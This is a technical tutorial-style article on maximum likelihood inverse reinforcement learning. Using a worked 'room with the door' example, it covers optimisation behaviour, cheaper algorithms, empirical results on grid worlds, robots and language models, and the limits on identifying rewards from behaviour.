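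In other cases, however, the ordinary likelihood works better. Suppose an agent has only one available action, which leads into mud half the time. Its behaviour is no evidence of whether it likes or dislikes mud, and the ordinary likelihood of its choices is 1 for every possible weight. But if the only recorded episode happens to end in mud, the recorded total for mud is higher than the expected total, so the simplified gradient raises the weight for mud every round, as if the agent had gone there on purpose. More demonstrations weaken this effect because chance outcomes tend to average out. The ordinary likelihood seems safer when there are few demonstrations and the environment involves a lot of chance.

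### One step in the room with the door

The following calculation uses soft values, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the ordinary likelihood, in which all ten choices count equally. The reward for leaving stays at g = 0, and w starts at 0.

The previous section found that the soft value of the room is then about 1.80 and the probability of leaving about 0.165. One more unit of w raises the value of the room by 3.36, the expected number of stays, and so raises the value of staying by 1 + 0.9 × 3.36 = 4.03. The average gradient per choice is

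(0.2 − 0.835) × 4.03 ≈ −2.56

With a step size of 0.5, the new w is −1.28. Solving the room again gives a soft value of about 0.315 and a door probability of exp(−0.315), or about 0.73. This one step raises the probability of the ten recorded choices from about 0.0000004 to 0.0059. The highest possible probability is 0.0067, which requires a door probability of 0.8 and therefore a w of about −1.587.

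| | w | Door probability | Gradient per choice | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.165 | −2.56 | 0.0000004 |
| After one step | −1.28 | 0.73 | −0.09 | 0.0059 |
| Best fit | −1.587 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0067 |

The gradient at w = −1.28 is only −0.09, so the next step moves w by less than 0.05. It takes more than 20 further steps of this kind to come within 0.01 of the best value. A step size of 4 would be about right near the maximum, but on the first step it would have moved w from 0 to about −10. This is why the 2011 algorithm allows a different step size in each round.

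If the agent had chosen to leave all ten times, w would have no best value. Every reduction in w would make the record a little more probable, so w would keep falling until the user stopped the algorithm, and the size of the inferred reward would depend on when that happened. Demonstrators who never vary their choices are common, especially when the demonstrations come from a computed optimal policy. The usual remedies are to limit the size of the weights or to penalize large ones.

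### One peak or several

Gradient ascent always moves uphill, so it can stop on a minor peak far below the highest one. A concave function has no minor peaks, because its slope never increases along any straight line and any point where the gradient is zero is a maximum. If the log-likelihood is concave, the random starting weights affect only how long the search takes.

With soft values, a linear reward and the discounted likelihood, the objective is concave in the weights. The recorded reward total is linear in the weights. The soft value of a state is convex in them, because a log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex and each sweep of value iteration preserves convexity. Subtracting V(s₀) from the reward total therefore gives a concave function. Zeng and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion from the link with maximum causal entropy.

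Troussard and colleagues claim concavity for the undiscounted likelihood as well, but this is not true in general. In the room with the door it does hold. Writing out the ten log-probabilities gives

L = 2w − 8.2V

where V, the soft value of the room, curves upwards in w. More generally, there is no problem if the environment is free of chance and every record runs to a terminal state with a fixed value. Each state value in the sum then has a negative coefficient. If transitions are random, the log-probability of a choice also contains the values of next states that the agent might have reached but did not. These have positive coefficients, and nothing cancels them, so they can bend the likelihood upwards in places. Zeng and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that the undiscounted likelihood is in fact not concave for one group of data in Rust's study of bus engines, where the distance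 a bus covers before the next decision is random.

The guarantee also doesn't hold if the reward function is not linear in its parameters. If a neural network computes the reward, the simple gradient still applies, with the derivative of the network's output in place of the feature. But the log-likelihood may have several peaks, and Zeng and colleagues can prove only that the gradient eventually becomes small.

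Vroman uses a different method for rewards of this kind. In her example, the demonstrator wants to be in cells that are both red and striped, which no sum of a weight for red and a weight for striped can express. Her modular algorithm first treats each state's reward as a separate number and moves these numbers along the gradient. It then fits a decision tree, a neural network or another function of the features to the adjusted numbers, and uses the fitted function as the reward in the next round. She compares this to taking a gradient step and projecting the result back onto the permitted functions. The fit can undo part of the step, so the likelihood may not rise in every round. She starts this version from zero reward because a random start may rank the states wrongly and need extra rounds to correct this.

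### Averaged values may have two solutions

The convergence question that Vroman left open matters in practice because even the inner calculation can go wrong when it uses the 2011 algorithm's averaged values.

The standard proof of convergence requires a non-expansion, which is an operator that never changes the state value by more than the largest change in any action value. Discounting then shrinks every error from one sweep to the next. The maximum, the plain average and the log-sum-exp are all non-expansions. The average under the Boltzmann policy is not, because changing the action values also changes the weights. For example, with β = 1, action values of 2 and 0 have a Boltzmann average of 1.76, and action values of 3 and −1 have one of 2.93. Each action value changes by 1, but the average changes by 1.17, which is still 1.05 after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.9.

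In *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Jain, Doshi and Banerjee report that Asadi and Littman pointed out this weakness in 2017 for SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of its own noisy behaviour. Jain and colleagues think that related methods probably share it. They mention a possible replacement, the mellowmax operator, which equals the log-sum-exp minus a constant that depends on the number of actions.

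In the example of the room with the door, the equation for averaged values has two stable solutions when γ = 0.99, β = 1, w = 0.1 and g = 0. In one, the room is worth about 0.12 and the agent leaves with probability 0.44. In the other, the room is worth about 9.95 and the agent leaves about once in 21,000 choices. Both are consistent because staying now gains the agent little if it expects to leave soon, but much more if it expects to keep receiving 0.1 at every step for a very long time. Repeated substitution converges to the first solution when it starts from V = 0 and to the second when it starts from V = 10.

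The same reward can thus give two very different likelihoods, depending on an initial value that most users would consider unimportant. The likelihood can also jump when w rises just above 0.289, because the first solution disappears and the door probability drops from 0.21 to practically zero. With a fixed number of sweeps, as in Vroman's experiments, the result is unique and smooth, but it depends on the starting values and the number of sweeps.

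At γ = 0.9, the room has only one solution for every w, but the likelihood is still hard to maximise because its gradient varies so much in size. At w = 0.42, the average gradient per choice is about −70, compared with −0.55 at w = 0. If the random starting weight were 0.42, a step of size 0.5 would send w to about −35. The gradient there is only 0.2, so the algorithm would need more than 300 rounds to return. With soft values, the gradient in this room never exceeds about 8 in size. Shrinking any unusually large step also prevents such a jump, and Vroman reports that the 2011 algorithm behaved well in all her tests. Still, soft values are easier to recommend on mathematical grounds, provided that they also describe the demonstrator.

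### Making the inner problem cheaper

Solving the planning problem again in every round takes up nearly all the computing time. Reducing the error of value iteration a thousandfold can take 66 sweeps over all the states at γ = 0.9 and almost 700 at γ = 0.99. At the higher discount factor, 1,000 rounds could require about 700,000 sweeps. Starting each round from the previous round's values helps, because a small change in the reward usually changes the values only a little.

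Economists met the same difficulty first. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has an inner loop that solves the planning problem to high accuracy and an outer loop that improves the likelihood. The 2011 algorithm has the same structure, which works well for a few hundred states but not when the state consists of many continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds.

#### Estimating the policy first

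One alternative avoids the inner loop. The observer first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the recorded frequencies, and then works backwards to the reward. In the room with the door this takes three lines. The estimated door probability is 0.8. Because leaving is worth 0 and its log-probability is 0 − V, the soft value of the room is V = −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223. Staying must then be worth 0.223 + log 0.2 ≈ −1.386, and subtracting the discounted value of the room gives

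w = −1.386 − 0.9 × 0.223 ≈ −1.587

This is the same value that the gradient loop approaches slowly. But the method needs good estimates of the frequencies in every state, and when there are many states, most may appear in the record once or never. Zeng and colleagues warn in the 2024 paper that poor estimates in the first stage can substantially bias the second. Other economists alternate between the two stages to reduce this bias, but doing so brings back much of the computation.

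#### One improvement per reward step

The 2022 paper by Zeng and colleagues keeps the likelihood but gives up solving the inner problem completely. Each round of their single-loop algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the soft action values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the Boltzmann policy for these values. This is one policy improvement, and it usually does not reach the best policy for the current reward.
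3. Draw one demonstration from the record and generate one trajectory with the new policy.
4. Change the reward weights in proportion to the difference between the two discounted feature totals.

The policy can lag behind the reward, so that the feature totals come from an outdated policy. In the room with the door, suppose w = g = 0 and the current policy stays or leaves with equal probability. One policy improvement raises the probability of staying to 0.757, compared with 0.835 in the full solution. The expected gradient per episode is then −2.12 instead of −3.11, so it has the right sign but only about two thirds of the right size. A second improvement without any change in w would bring it to −2.99.

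Zeng and colleagues control the lag by changing the reward slowly. They show that

new lag ≤ γ × old lag + constant × last change in the reward

where the lag is the largest difference between the soft action values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. If the reward changes in small enough steps, the policy catches up faster than the reward moves away. From this they derive a bound on the number of rounds needed to make the gradient small, even for nonlinear rewards.

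The guarantee assumes that, under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. An absorbing state violates this assumption by definition, so the theorem does not cover the room with the door or any other task that ends in such a state. The algorithm may still work on these tasks, and Zeng and colleagues test it on simulated robots whose episodes can end in a fall. Each round also takes more computation than the description suggests, because finding the exact values of even a fixed policy takes a long calculation in a large environment. In practice, a few updates of an ordinary reinforcement learning method replace steps 1 and 2, which introduces some error.

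A competing method, IQ-Learn, removes the nesting by learning the soft action values directly from the demonstrations and then computing the reward from them as r = Q − γV, with V averaged over the next states. This is efficient for imitating the demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues object that the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately and depend on how the original environment works, so the reward is unreliable in other environments.

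#### Learning without transition probabilities

All these methods need the transition probabilities or a simulator in their place. If the observer has neither, the 2024 paper suggests first estimating the probabilities from the record, then adding a penalty that keeps the agent away from regions where the estimate is uncertain.

Jain and colleagues instead adapt the 2011 algorithm so that it learns action values from sampled transitions. Their starting point is Q-learning, which updates Q after every observed move from s to s′:

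Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r(s, a) + γ × (value of s′)]

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Ordinary Q-learning uses the largest action value in s′ as the value of s′, but the maximum has no gradient where two actions tie for best. Jain and colleagues try two smooth replacements. Q-softmax uses the average under the Boltzmann policy, as the 2011 algorithm does, and shares its problem with convergence. Q-averaging uses the plain average over all actions and always converges for a fixed reward. Both versions update the derivatives of Q with the same rule, with the feature in place of the reward, and neither uses the transition probabilities.

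Q-averaging is inconsistent, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, because it models an agent that prefers better actions now but expects to choose completely at random from the next step on. They treat this as an acceptable approximation, and Q-averaging does better than Q-softmax in their experiments, which the next section covers. But the approximation changes the inferred reward. The table gives the best-fitting w for the same ten choices in the room with the door, with g = 0, γ = 0.9 and β = 1.

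| Value given to a state | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the action values (Q-averaging) | −0.76 |
| Average under the Boltzmann policy (2011 algorithm) | −1.14 |
| Largest action value | −1.39 |
| Soft value | −1.59 |

All four models predict a door probability of exactly 0.8, so the likelihood is the same in every row, but the most negative estimate is about twice the size of the least negative. Replacing one operator with another to save time or guarantee convergence therefore also changes the assumptions about the demonstrator, and the fit to the data does not show this change.

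## How well the method recovers rewards and behaviour

An IRL algorithm can fit the demonstrations and behave well without having found the right reward. Studies of MLIRL use three measures of success, which can disagree:

- likelihood: how probable the demonstrations are under the learned reward;
- performance: how much true reward an agent collects with a policy computed from the learned reward;
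- closeness: how similar the learned reward is to the true one.

To measure performance or closeness, the experimenter has to know the true reward, usually because they wrote it.

Suppose that a person in the room with the door chooses by soft values and that their true reward is w = −1.587 and g = 0. The best plan is to leave at once. An estimate of w = −10 leads to the same plan, so it performs perfectly. But it makes staying so improbable that the ten recorded choices, which include two stays, have a probability of about two in a billion instead of 0.0067. An estimate of w = 0 and g = 15.87 also leads to the right plan, and it reaches the highest possible likelihood, 0.0067. Yet it describes someone who doesn't mind the room and wants a large prize behind the door, whereas the real person dislikes staying. Only comparing the estimated reward with the true one would reveal this mistake.

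### Grid worlds

The figure of 0.1662 for Vroman's five-by-five puddle grid is a likelihood, so it shows only a good fit to the path the algorithm learned from. The learned weights look sensible, but she does not compare them with a true reward.

Her main experiment also measured performance. She divided a 16-by-16 grid into 16 square regions and gave each region a random weight in the true reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of a random transition. The demonstrations came from the optimal policy and stopped after 60 steps. She compared the 2011 algorithm with six others, including maximum causal entropy IRL and policy matching, which adjusts the reward until the learned policy's choices resemble the demonstrator's.

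With enough demonstrations, the 2011 algorithm and policy matching collected the most true reward. Methods that gave the demonstrations a higher likelihood generally performed better. Maximum causal entropy IRL had by far the lowest likelihood because it gave the second-best region the highest weight. However, Vroman ran it for 100 rounds and the other methods for 1,000, so the result is weak evidence against it. She averaged the results over only five repetitions.

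A method that fits the choices well in such tests may also perform well, but neither result shows which reward is correct. For example, Q-averaging did better than Q-softmax in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, but the two can fit the same choices equally well with different rewards.

Vroman's test with red and striped cells is a clearer example of a good policy with a wrong reward. The 2011 algorithm did worse than an agent that moved at random, because its reward is linear. Her modular algorithm with a decision tree learned to act optimally from a few demonstrations, but the tree also gave a fairly high reward to white cells, which the demonstrator had only crossed on the way to the goal.

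An error like this may do no harm until the environment changes. Vroman notes that researchers usually test a learned reward in the environment that produced the demonstrations, and that she saw no overfitting when she did this. She therefore trained her modular algorithm on random three-by-three grids and tested it on ten new ones. One feature marked the goal, and two irrelevant features each marked about half the cells. A linear reward led to optimal performance after five training examples, while quadratic and cubic rewards needed at least 25. This is a harder test of the reward because the goal moves and the algorithm has to learn which feature matters, but it still measures performance.

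### Demonstrators with different aims

A single reward cannot describe a group of people who want different things. If nobody has labelled the demonstrations by aim, Vroman sorts them with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. The user chooses the number of clusters, and each cluster starts with random reward weights and a random share of the demonstrations. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

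1. For each demonstration, compute the probability that it belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's share multiplied by the likelihood of the demonstration under the cluster's reward.
2. For each cluster, set the share to the average of these probabilities, and run MLIRL on all the demonstrations with the probabilities as weights.

Suppose half the visitors to the room leave with probability 0.8 at each step and the other half with probability 0.2. A visitor who leaves at once belongs to the first group with probability 0.8. A visitor who stays once and then leaves is equally likely to belong to either group, because visitors in both groups do this with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

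In a small grid with puddles, Vroman used five demonstrations from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them, and allowed five clusters. The algorithm found two distinct policies and three duplicates, and divided ambiguous paths between the clusters. This shows that the algorithm can separate people by their behaviour.

She then used a driving simulator with a three-lane highway. One person imitated four kinds of driver, three times each: a safe driver, a student who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and two who tried to hit every car. Given one more demonstration by the student, the algorithm estimated which clusters it probably came from, averaged their rewards accordingly and computed the best policy for the average.

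This policy fell short of the student's own policy by 0.32 in value when the second step used MLIRL, by 0.44 with maximum causal entropy IRL, and by 1.37 to 1.78 with the other five methods. Learning a single reward from all the drivers together gave a loss of 1.45, so for four of the seven methods clustering was worse than ignoring the differences between drivers. One of the four was policy matching, which had performed about as well as MLIRL in the grid world. The likelihood-based methods have a natural advantage here because the second step of EM maximizes the likelihood. These results measure performance for one test driver, and Vroman does not report how close the four learned rewards were to the drivers' aims.

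### Sailing into the wind

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that an algorithm can do well in grid worlds with random rewards, like Vroman's, just by finding the best spot. They built two grids with more structure. In one, the agent has to follow a narrow passage beside a pit to reach the best corner. A maximum likelihood method with optimal action values scored 0.987 there, compared with 0.996 for the demonstrator. Policy matching and an older method, the multiplicative weights algorithm (MWAL), also scored above 0.95.

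The methods differed much more on a sailing problem, in which a boat has to reach a goal quickly while the wind changes at random. The true reward has six weights, one of which is a penalty of 100,000 for sailing straight into the wind. Each method learned from 5,120 demonstrations, and the table gives averages over ten runs. The one-step versions save time by using only one step of lookahead to compute the derivatives.

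| Method | Return under the true reward (demonstrator: −11.76) | States with the demonstrator's action |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | 93.87% |
| Maximum likelihood, one-step | −11.76 | 94.53% |
| Policy matching | −1,630.48 | 90.90% |
| Policy matching, one-step | −416.44 | 93.91% |
| MWAL | −15,440.31 | 83.87% |
| MWAL, one-step | −16,814.30 | 86.29% |

The right-hand column gives another measure of behaviour, agreement with the demonstrator, but high agreement does not guarantee a good return. One-step policy matching agreed with the demonstrator as often as full maximum likelihood did, but its return was about 35 times worse. Ratia and colleagues explain that most of the shortfall came from a few wrong actions, in which the boat sailed into the wind. In other states, choosing a different action from the demonstrator may not lower the return, since several actions can be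 equally good.

The one-step version of maximum likelihood took about 35 seconds, compared with 332 for the full version, and performed no worse. This is good evidence that maximum likelihood can produce an excellent policy given plenty of demonstrations. Ratia and colleagues knew all six true weights but report only returns and matching actions, so their results don't show whether the learned weights were right.

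### Guarantees of convergence

More recently, Zeng and colleagues proved a convergence rate for the single-loop algorithm described earlier. After K rounds, the average squared gradient is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Besides the assumption that rules out absorbing states, the proof requires exact soft action values and a reward that changes smoothly with its parameters. The algorithm is guaranteed to approach the highest likelihood only if the reward is linear.

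*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to certain neural reward networks with one hidden layer of m units. If m is very large, the network is almost linear in its weights near their starting values. The objective is then nearly concave, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so in the limit every point with a zero gradient is a global maximum. The paper also drops the assumption of exact action values, but the guaranteed convergence is much slower, since halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

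Zhang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward. However, they bound the difference in likelihood between the learned reward and the true one, and they further assume that the observer already knows the true reward for one action. A small difference in likelihood can accompany a large difference in reward. In the room with the door, suppose the observer knows that g = 0 and the true w is −10, so that the agent almost always leaves. An estimate of −20 for w doubles the reward lost by staying but lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.0004 per choice.

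Their formula for the number of demonstrations required is also hard to take literally. For γ = 0.9, a likelihood gap of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it gives about 18 demonstrations with 64 hidden units and less than one with 1,000.

### Simulated robots

Both groups tested their algorithms on simulated robots, with a single demonstration for each task. On the Hopper task in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the demonstrator scored 3,593, while behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the recorded action in each state, scored 20. Zeng and colleagues' method scored 3,090 with a reward that depended only on the state and 3,122 with one that also depended on the action.

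The method's advantage over other IRL methods was much smaller. On each robot, the better of its two versions beat f-IRL, which matches how often the demonstrator visits each state, by only 1 to 9 per cent. On Half-Cheetah, the version with actions did worse than f-IRL.

Zhang and colleagues' method scored higher than f-IRL on all four of their robots, though IQ-Learn scored higher than their method on Hopper, with 3,546 against 3,263. These scores do not test the theorem directly, because it assumes a very wide network and a finite set of actions, whereas their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and the robots chose from a continuous range of actions. All these figures measure performance in the environment where the algorithm learned.

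Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to testing the reward. They learned a state-only reward from a four-legged robot called Ant, then used it to train a disabled version of the robot, for which the old movements no longer work. An agent trained on the true reward scored 320. One trained on the learned reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL and −1 for IQ-Learn.

If training went equally well, a reward equivalent to the true one should have brought the disabled robot to a score close to 320. The learned reward therefore seems to contain some of the information about the task that applies beyond the original robot, but not all of it. We cannot tell from the score alone which part of the reward is wrong.

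### Learning with a shorter horizon

Most of these methods assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that a discount factor lower than the true one often gives better results. They tested maximum entropy IRL and an older linear programming method on four grid worlds, two with a few goals and two in which the reward depended on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99 in all four. For each learned policy, they counted the states in which it chose a different action from the demonstrator's.

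The best discount factor was below 0.99 for both methods, in all four tasks and with every amount of data. An observer can find a good value by cross-validation, learning from 80 per cent of the recorded choices with each of 20 discount factors and keeping the factor that best predicts the remaining 20 per cent. This worked nearly as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy.

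Xu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between two errors. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, R the largest possible reward, N the number of recorded choices, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that can be optimal at the discount factor γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

The first term of the bound is the error from having too little data, and it grows with γ. The second is the error from planning with too short a horizon, and it disappears when γ = γ₀. The bound is very loose. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, while no policy can be worth more than 100R.

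Xu and colleagues also make the doubtful claim that |Π| rises from 1 at γ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ approaches 1. If the observer may choose any reward for each state and action, every policy can be optimal at γ = 0, given a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for the others. The claim might hold in another form when a few features restrict the reward, and the experiments do not depend on it.

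The study shows better imitation, but a shorter horizon can make the learned reward worse. Suppose the observer of the room knows that w = 0 and estimates only g, using soft values. From the same ten choices, the observer would estimate g ≈ 3.0 at γ = 0.5, 15.9 at γ = 0.9 and 161 at γ = 0.99. Each estimate gives a door probability of exactly 0.8 when used with its own γ. If someone uses the estimate of 3.0 with γ = 0.9, the predicted door probability falls to 0.34, so a reward learned with a short horizon is safe to use only with that horizon.

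### Language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In IRL terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Plain imitation usually means supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tokens of human-written demonstrations more probable. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) applies maximum likelihood IRL instead. The method looks for a reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible, and defines that policy using a reference model, normally the fine-tuned one.

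According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), fine-tuning and IRL maximise the same likelihood, but IRL also requires the policy to be optimal under some reward. This requirement alone may not change the learned policy. Suppose, as is common, that the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward) and rescales the results. Suppose also that the reference model considers two answers to a prompt equally likely, and people choose the first in 8 of 10 demonstrations. Fine-tuning raises the first answer's probability to 0.8. IRL infers that its reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than the second's, which also gives it a probability of 0.8. Any gain from IRL would have to come from text that the demonstrations do not cover, where a reward may generalise better than a copy of the behaviour.

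Theory also gives reasons to expect such a gain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites a result that the possible loss from plain imitation grows with the square of the number of steps, so a response twice as long may lose four times as much. This is because an early mistake can lead the model into text unlike any demonstration, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. A learned reward also lets the model depart from the demonstrations when another response would better serve the inferred aim.

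Some experimental support comes from a related method. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward from a small set of features of the whole response. They train a simple classifier to tell the demonstrations from the model's own responses, rather than maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. They then use the reward to choose among several responses or to train the model further, and report improvements for both a base model and one that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The improvement on the fine-tuned model suggests that demonstrations contain useful information that plain imitation misses.

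These improvements are in behaviour. Nobody knows the true reward behind human-written text, so the recovered reward cannot be compared with it, as it could be in a grid world. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes demonstrations as especially useful for personalised and open-ended tasks. Many of these tasks also have no agreed right answer, which makes even performance hard to judge.

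## Which rewards the likelihood cannot tell apart

A longer record does not always bring the inferred reward closer to the true one. The previous section showed that, in the room with the door, w = −1.587 with g = 0 and w = 0 with g = 15.87 fit the ten choices equally well. The two rewards would still fit equally well if the observer recorded a million choices and the agent left in 800,000 of them.

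A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. With unlimited data, the observer knows exactly how often the agent chooses each action in every state it visits. If two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities in all those states, every possible record has the same likelihood under both, and MLIRL gives no reason to prefer either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this does not matter in an application where all the rewards that fit would lead to the same decision.

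In the rest of this section, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and β are known, and values are soft values unless another model is named. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also ambiguous.

### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 and showed that it never changes which policies are optimal. The agent in effect loses Φ(s) whenever it acts in state s and gains Φ(s′) on arriving in the next state. Over an endless trajectory these gains and losses cancel, except for the first −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

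Soft-optimal choices do not change either, and the proof is short. Let Q and V be the soft values under r, and try V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) as the soft value under r′. The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel, so that

Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V′(s′) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action value in state s has fallen by the same amount, Φ(s). Subtracting a constant from every input to a log-sum-exp subtracts it from the result, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) calls the shift identity. The soft value computed from Q′ is therefore V(s) − Φ(s), as assumed, and this is the correct soft value because the soft Bellman equation has only one solution. The choice probabilities are unchanged because they depend only on Q − V, and Q and V have both fallen by Φ(s).

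If every episode continues forever, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, for example, setting Φ = −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward. Such a constant therefore cannot be detected from any record of behaviour. With a terminal state, the same argument works only if the reward after the end rises by the same constant. If that reward stays at zero while w rises from −1.587 to −0.587 and g from 0 to 1, the door probability falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

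To keep the after-end reward at zero in the room with the door, Φ must be zero in the absorbing state, and Skalse and colleagues build this condition into their definition. That leaves only the room's own potential to vary. Setting it to −x adds x to the reward for leaving and x − 0.9x = 0.1x to the reward for staying. Starting from w = −1.587 and g = 0, this produces the line

w = −1.587 + 0.1g

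Every pair on the line gives the agent an 80 per cent chance of leaving. The agent dislikes the room if g = 0, since w is then −1.587, but likes it if g = 20, since w is then +0.413. In the second case, staying for one step delays a prize of 20, a loss of 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. The reward for staying offsets only 0.413 of this, so the net loss is again 1.587. The observer can infer the reward for staying minus the loss from delay, but can't tell whether the reward itself is positive or negative, because that depends on whether g is above or below 15.87 and the record contains no evidence about that.

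A different choice model would not help, because the maximum and the averages used in the other models shift in the same way as the log-sum-exp. The line therefore still has a slope of 0.1. It is w = −1.39 + 0.1g with optimal values and w = −1.14 + 0.1g with the 2011 algorithm's averaged values.

### A reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value. For β = 1 it is

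r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

We can check this by substituting the reward, which gives the action value log π(a | s) + v(s). The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the log-sum-exp of these values is v(s), and the Boltzmann formula gives back π. Only one reward is possible for a given v, because log π = Q − V holds for every soft-optimal agent and can be solved for r once V is known.

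By the theorem, the observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. In the room, choosing v = 0.223 gives g = 0 and w = −1.587, and choosing v = 20.223 gives g = 20 and w = 0.413. Any two rewards that depend on the state and action and fit the same policy differ only by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their value functions.

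Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they give only k − 1 independent numbers per state, and n unknowns remain. In Vroman's grid of 256 cells with four actions, a separate reward for every cell and action would mean 1,024 unknowns and only 768 known numbers. Her algorithm estimates 16 weights, one for each region. Even then, if the agent expects to continue forever, adding the same number to all 16 weights doesn't change the choice probabilities.

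Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the room this means w = g, which holds at only one point on the line, where both equal −1.763. The answer is unique because the assumption excludes any special reward for going through the door.

However, a state-only reward is not always identifiable. Suppose a boat has to alternate between harbour and sea. When γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in every harbour state and subtracting 1 in every sea state does not change the boat's choices, because each bonus is followed by a penalty of the same discounted size. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. No link connects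 the boat's harbour states with its sea states.

#### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Some authors let the reward also depend on the next state, which creates more ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to a puddle half the time and to dry ground otherwise. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 1,000 for the puddle and −998 for dry ground, so the agent chooses the same way under both. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such rewards, Boltzmann policies with optimal or soft values determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve each action's average reward over next states.

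This matters when someone uses the learned reward in another environment. If the same action always leads to the puddle there, an agent trained on the second reward will seek out puddles. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits perfectly in the first can have any average value in the second. They note that this result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, shaping is still a problem but the puddle example cannot arise.

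#### Why the noise helps

These theorems assume that the agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose it more reward. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) compares this assumption with a model used in early IRL work, in which "wind" sometimes blows the agent off course. The agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, including the best one. In the room, such an agent leaves 85 per cent of the time whenever w is below 0.1g, because leaving is then better. The observer learns only which side of a line the reward lies on, whereas under the theorems' assumption the observer would learn a line that the reward must lie on.

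In simulations on five-by-five grids, O'Briant finds that the wind model only partly identifies the payoffs and that the random preference shocks used in economics solve the problem. Her payoffs depend only on the cell, which removes much of the ambiguity that remains in the room. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about experts who always take the best action, or do so except for occasional random moves, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much. The paper also extends its identifiability results from entropy to other smooth bonuses for randomising.

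### Watching the agent in a second environment

The missing information can come from observing the same agent under different conditions. Suppose the room has a 4 in 9 chance of closing after each step, and that closing sends the agent to the absorbing state. Staying then leads to another choice only five times in nine, so the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This gives an agent that wants a prize behind the door a much stronger reason to leave immediately. The agent with w = −1.587 and g = 0 leaves 82 per cent of the time, hardly more than before, while the agent with w = 0.413 and g = 20 leaves more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

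The second set of choices gives another line, with a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the true reward lies where the two lines cross. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments with the same reward differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In the room, the zero reward after the end fixes that constant. They contrast this with earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who assumed optimal behaviour and could recover a state-only reward up to a shift and a scale by observing the agent in several suitably chosen environments.

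*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward stays ambiguous if some change to it, other than adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments. For example, if the agent also uses a second building where nothing has changed, the new risk of closure in the first building gives the observer no new information about the second.

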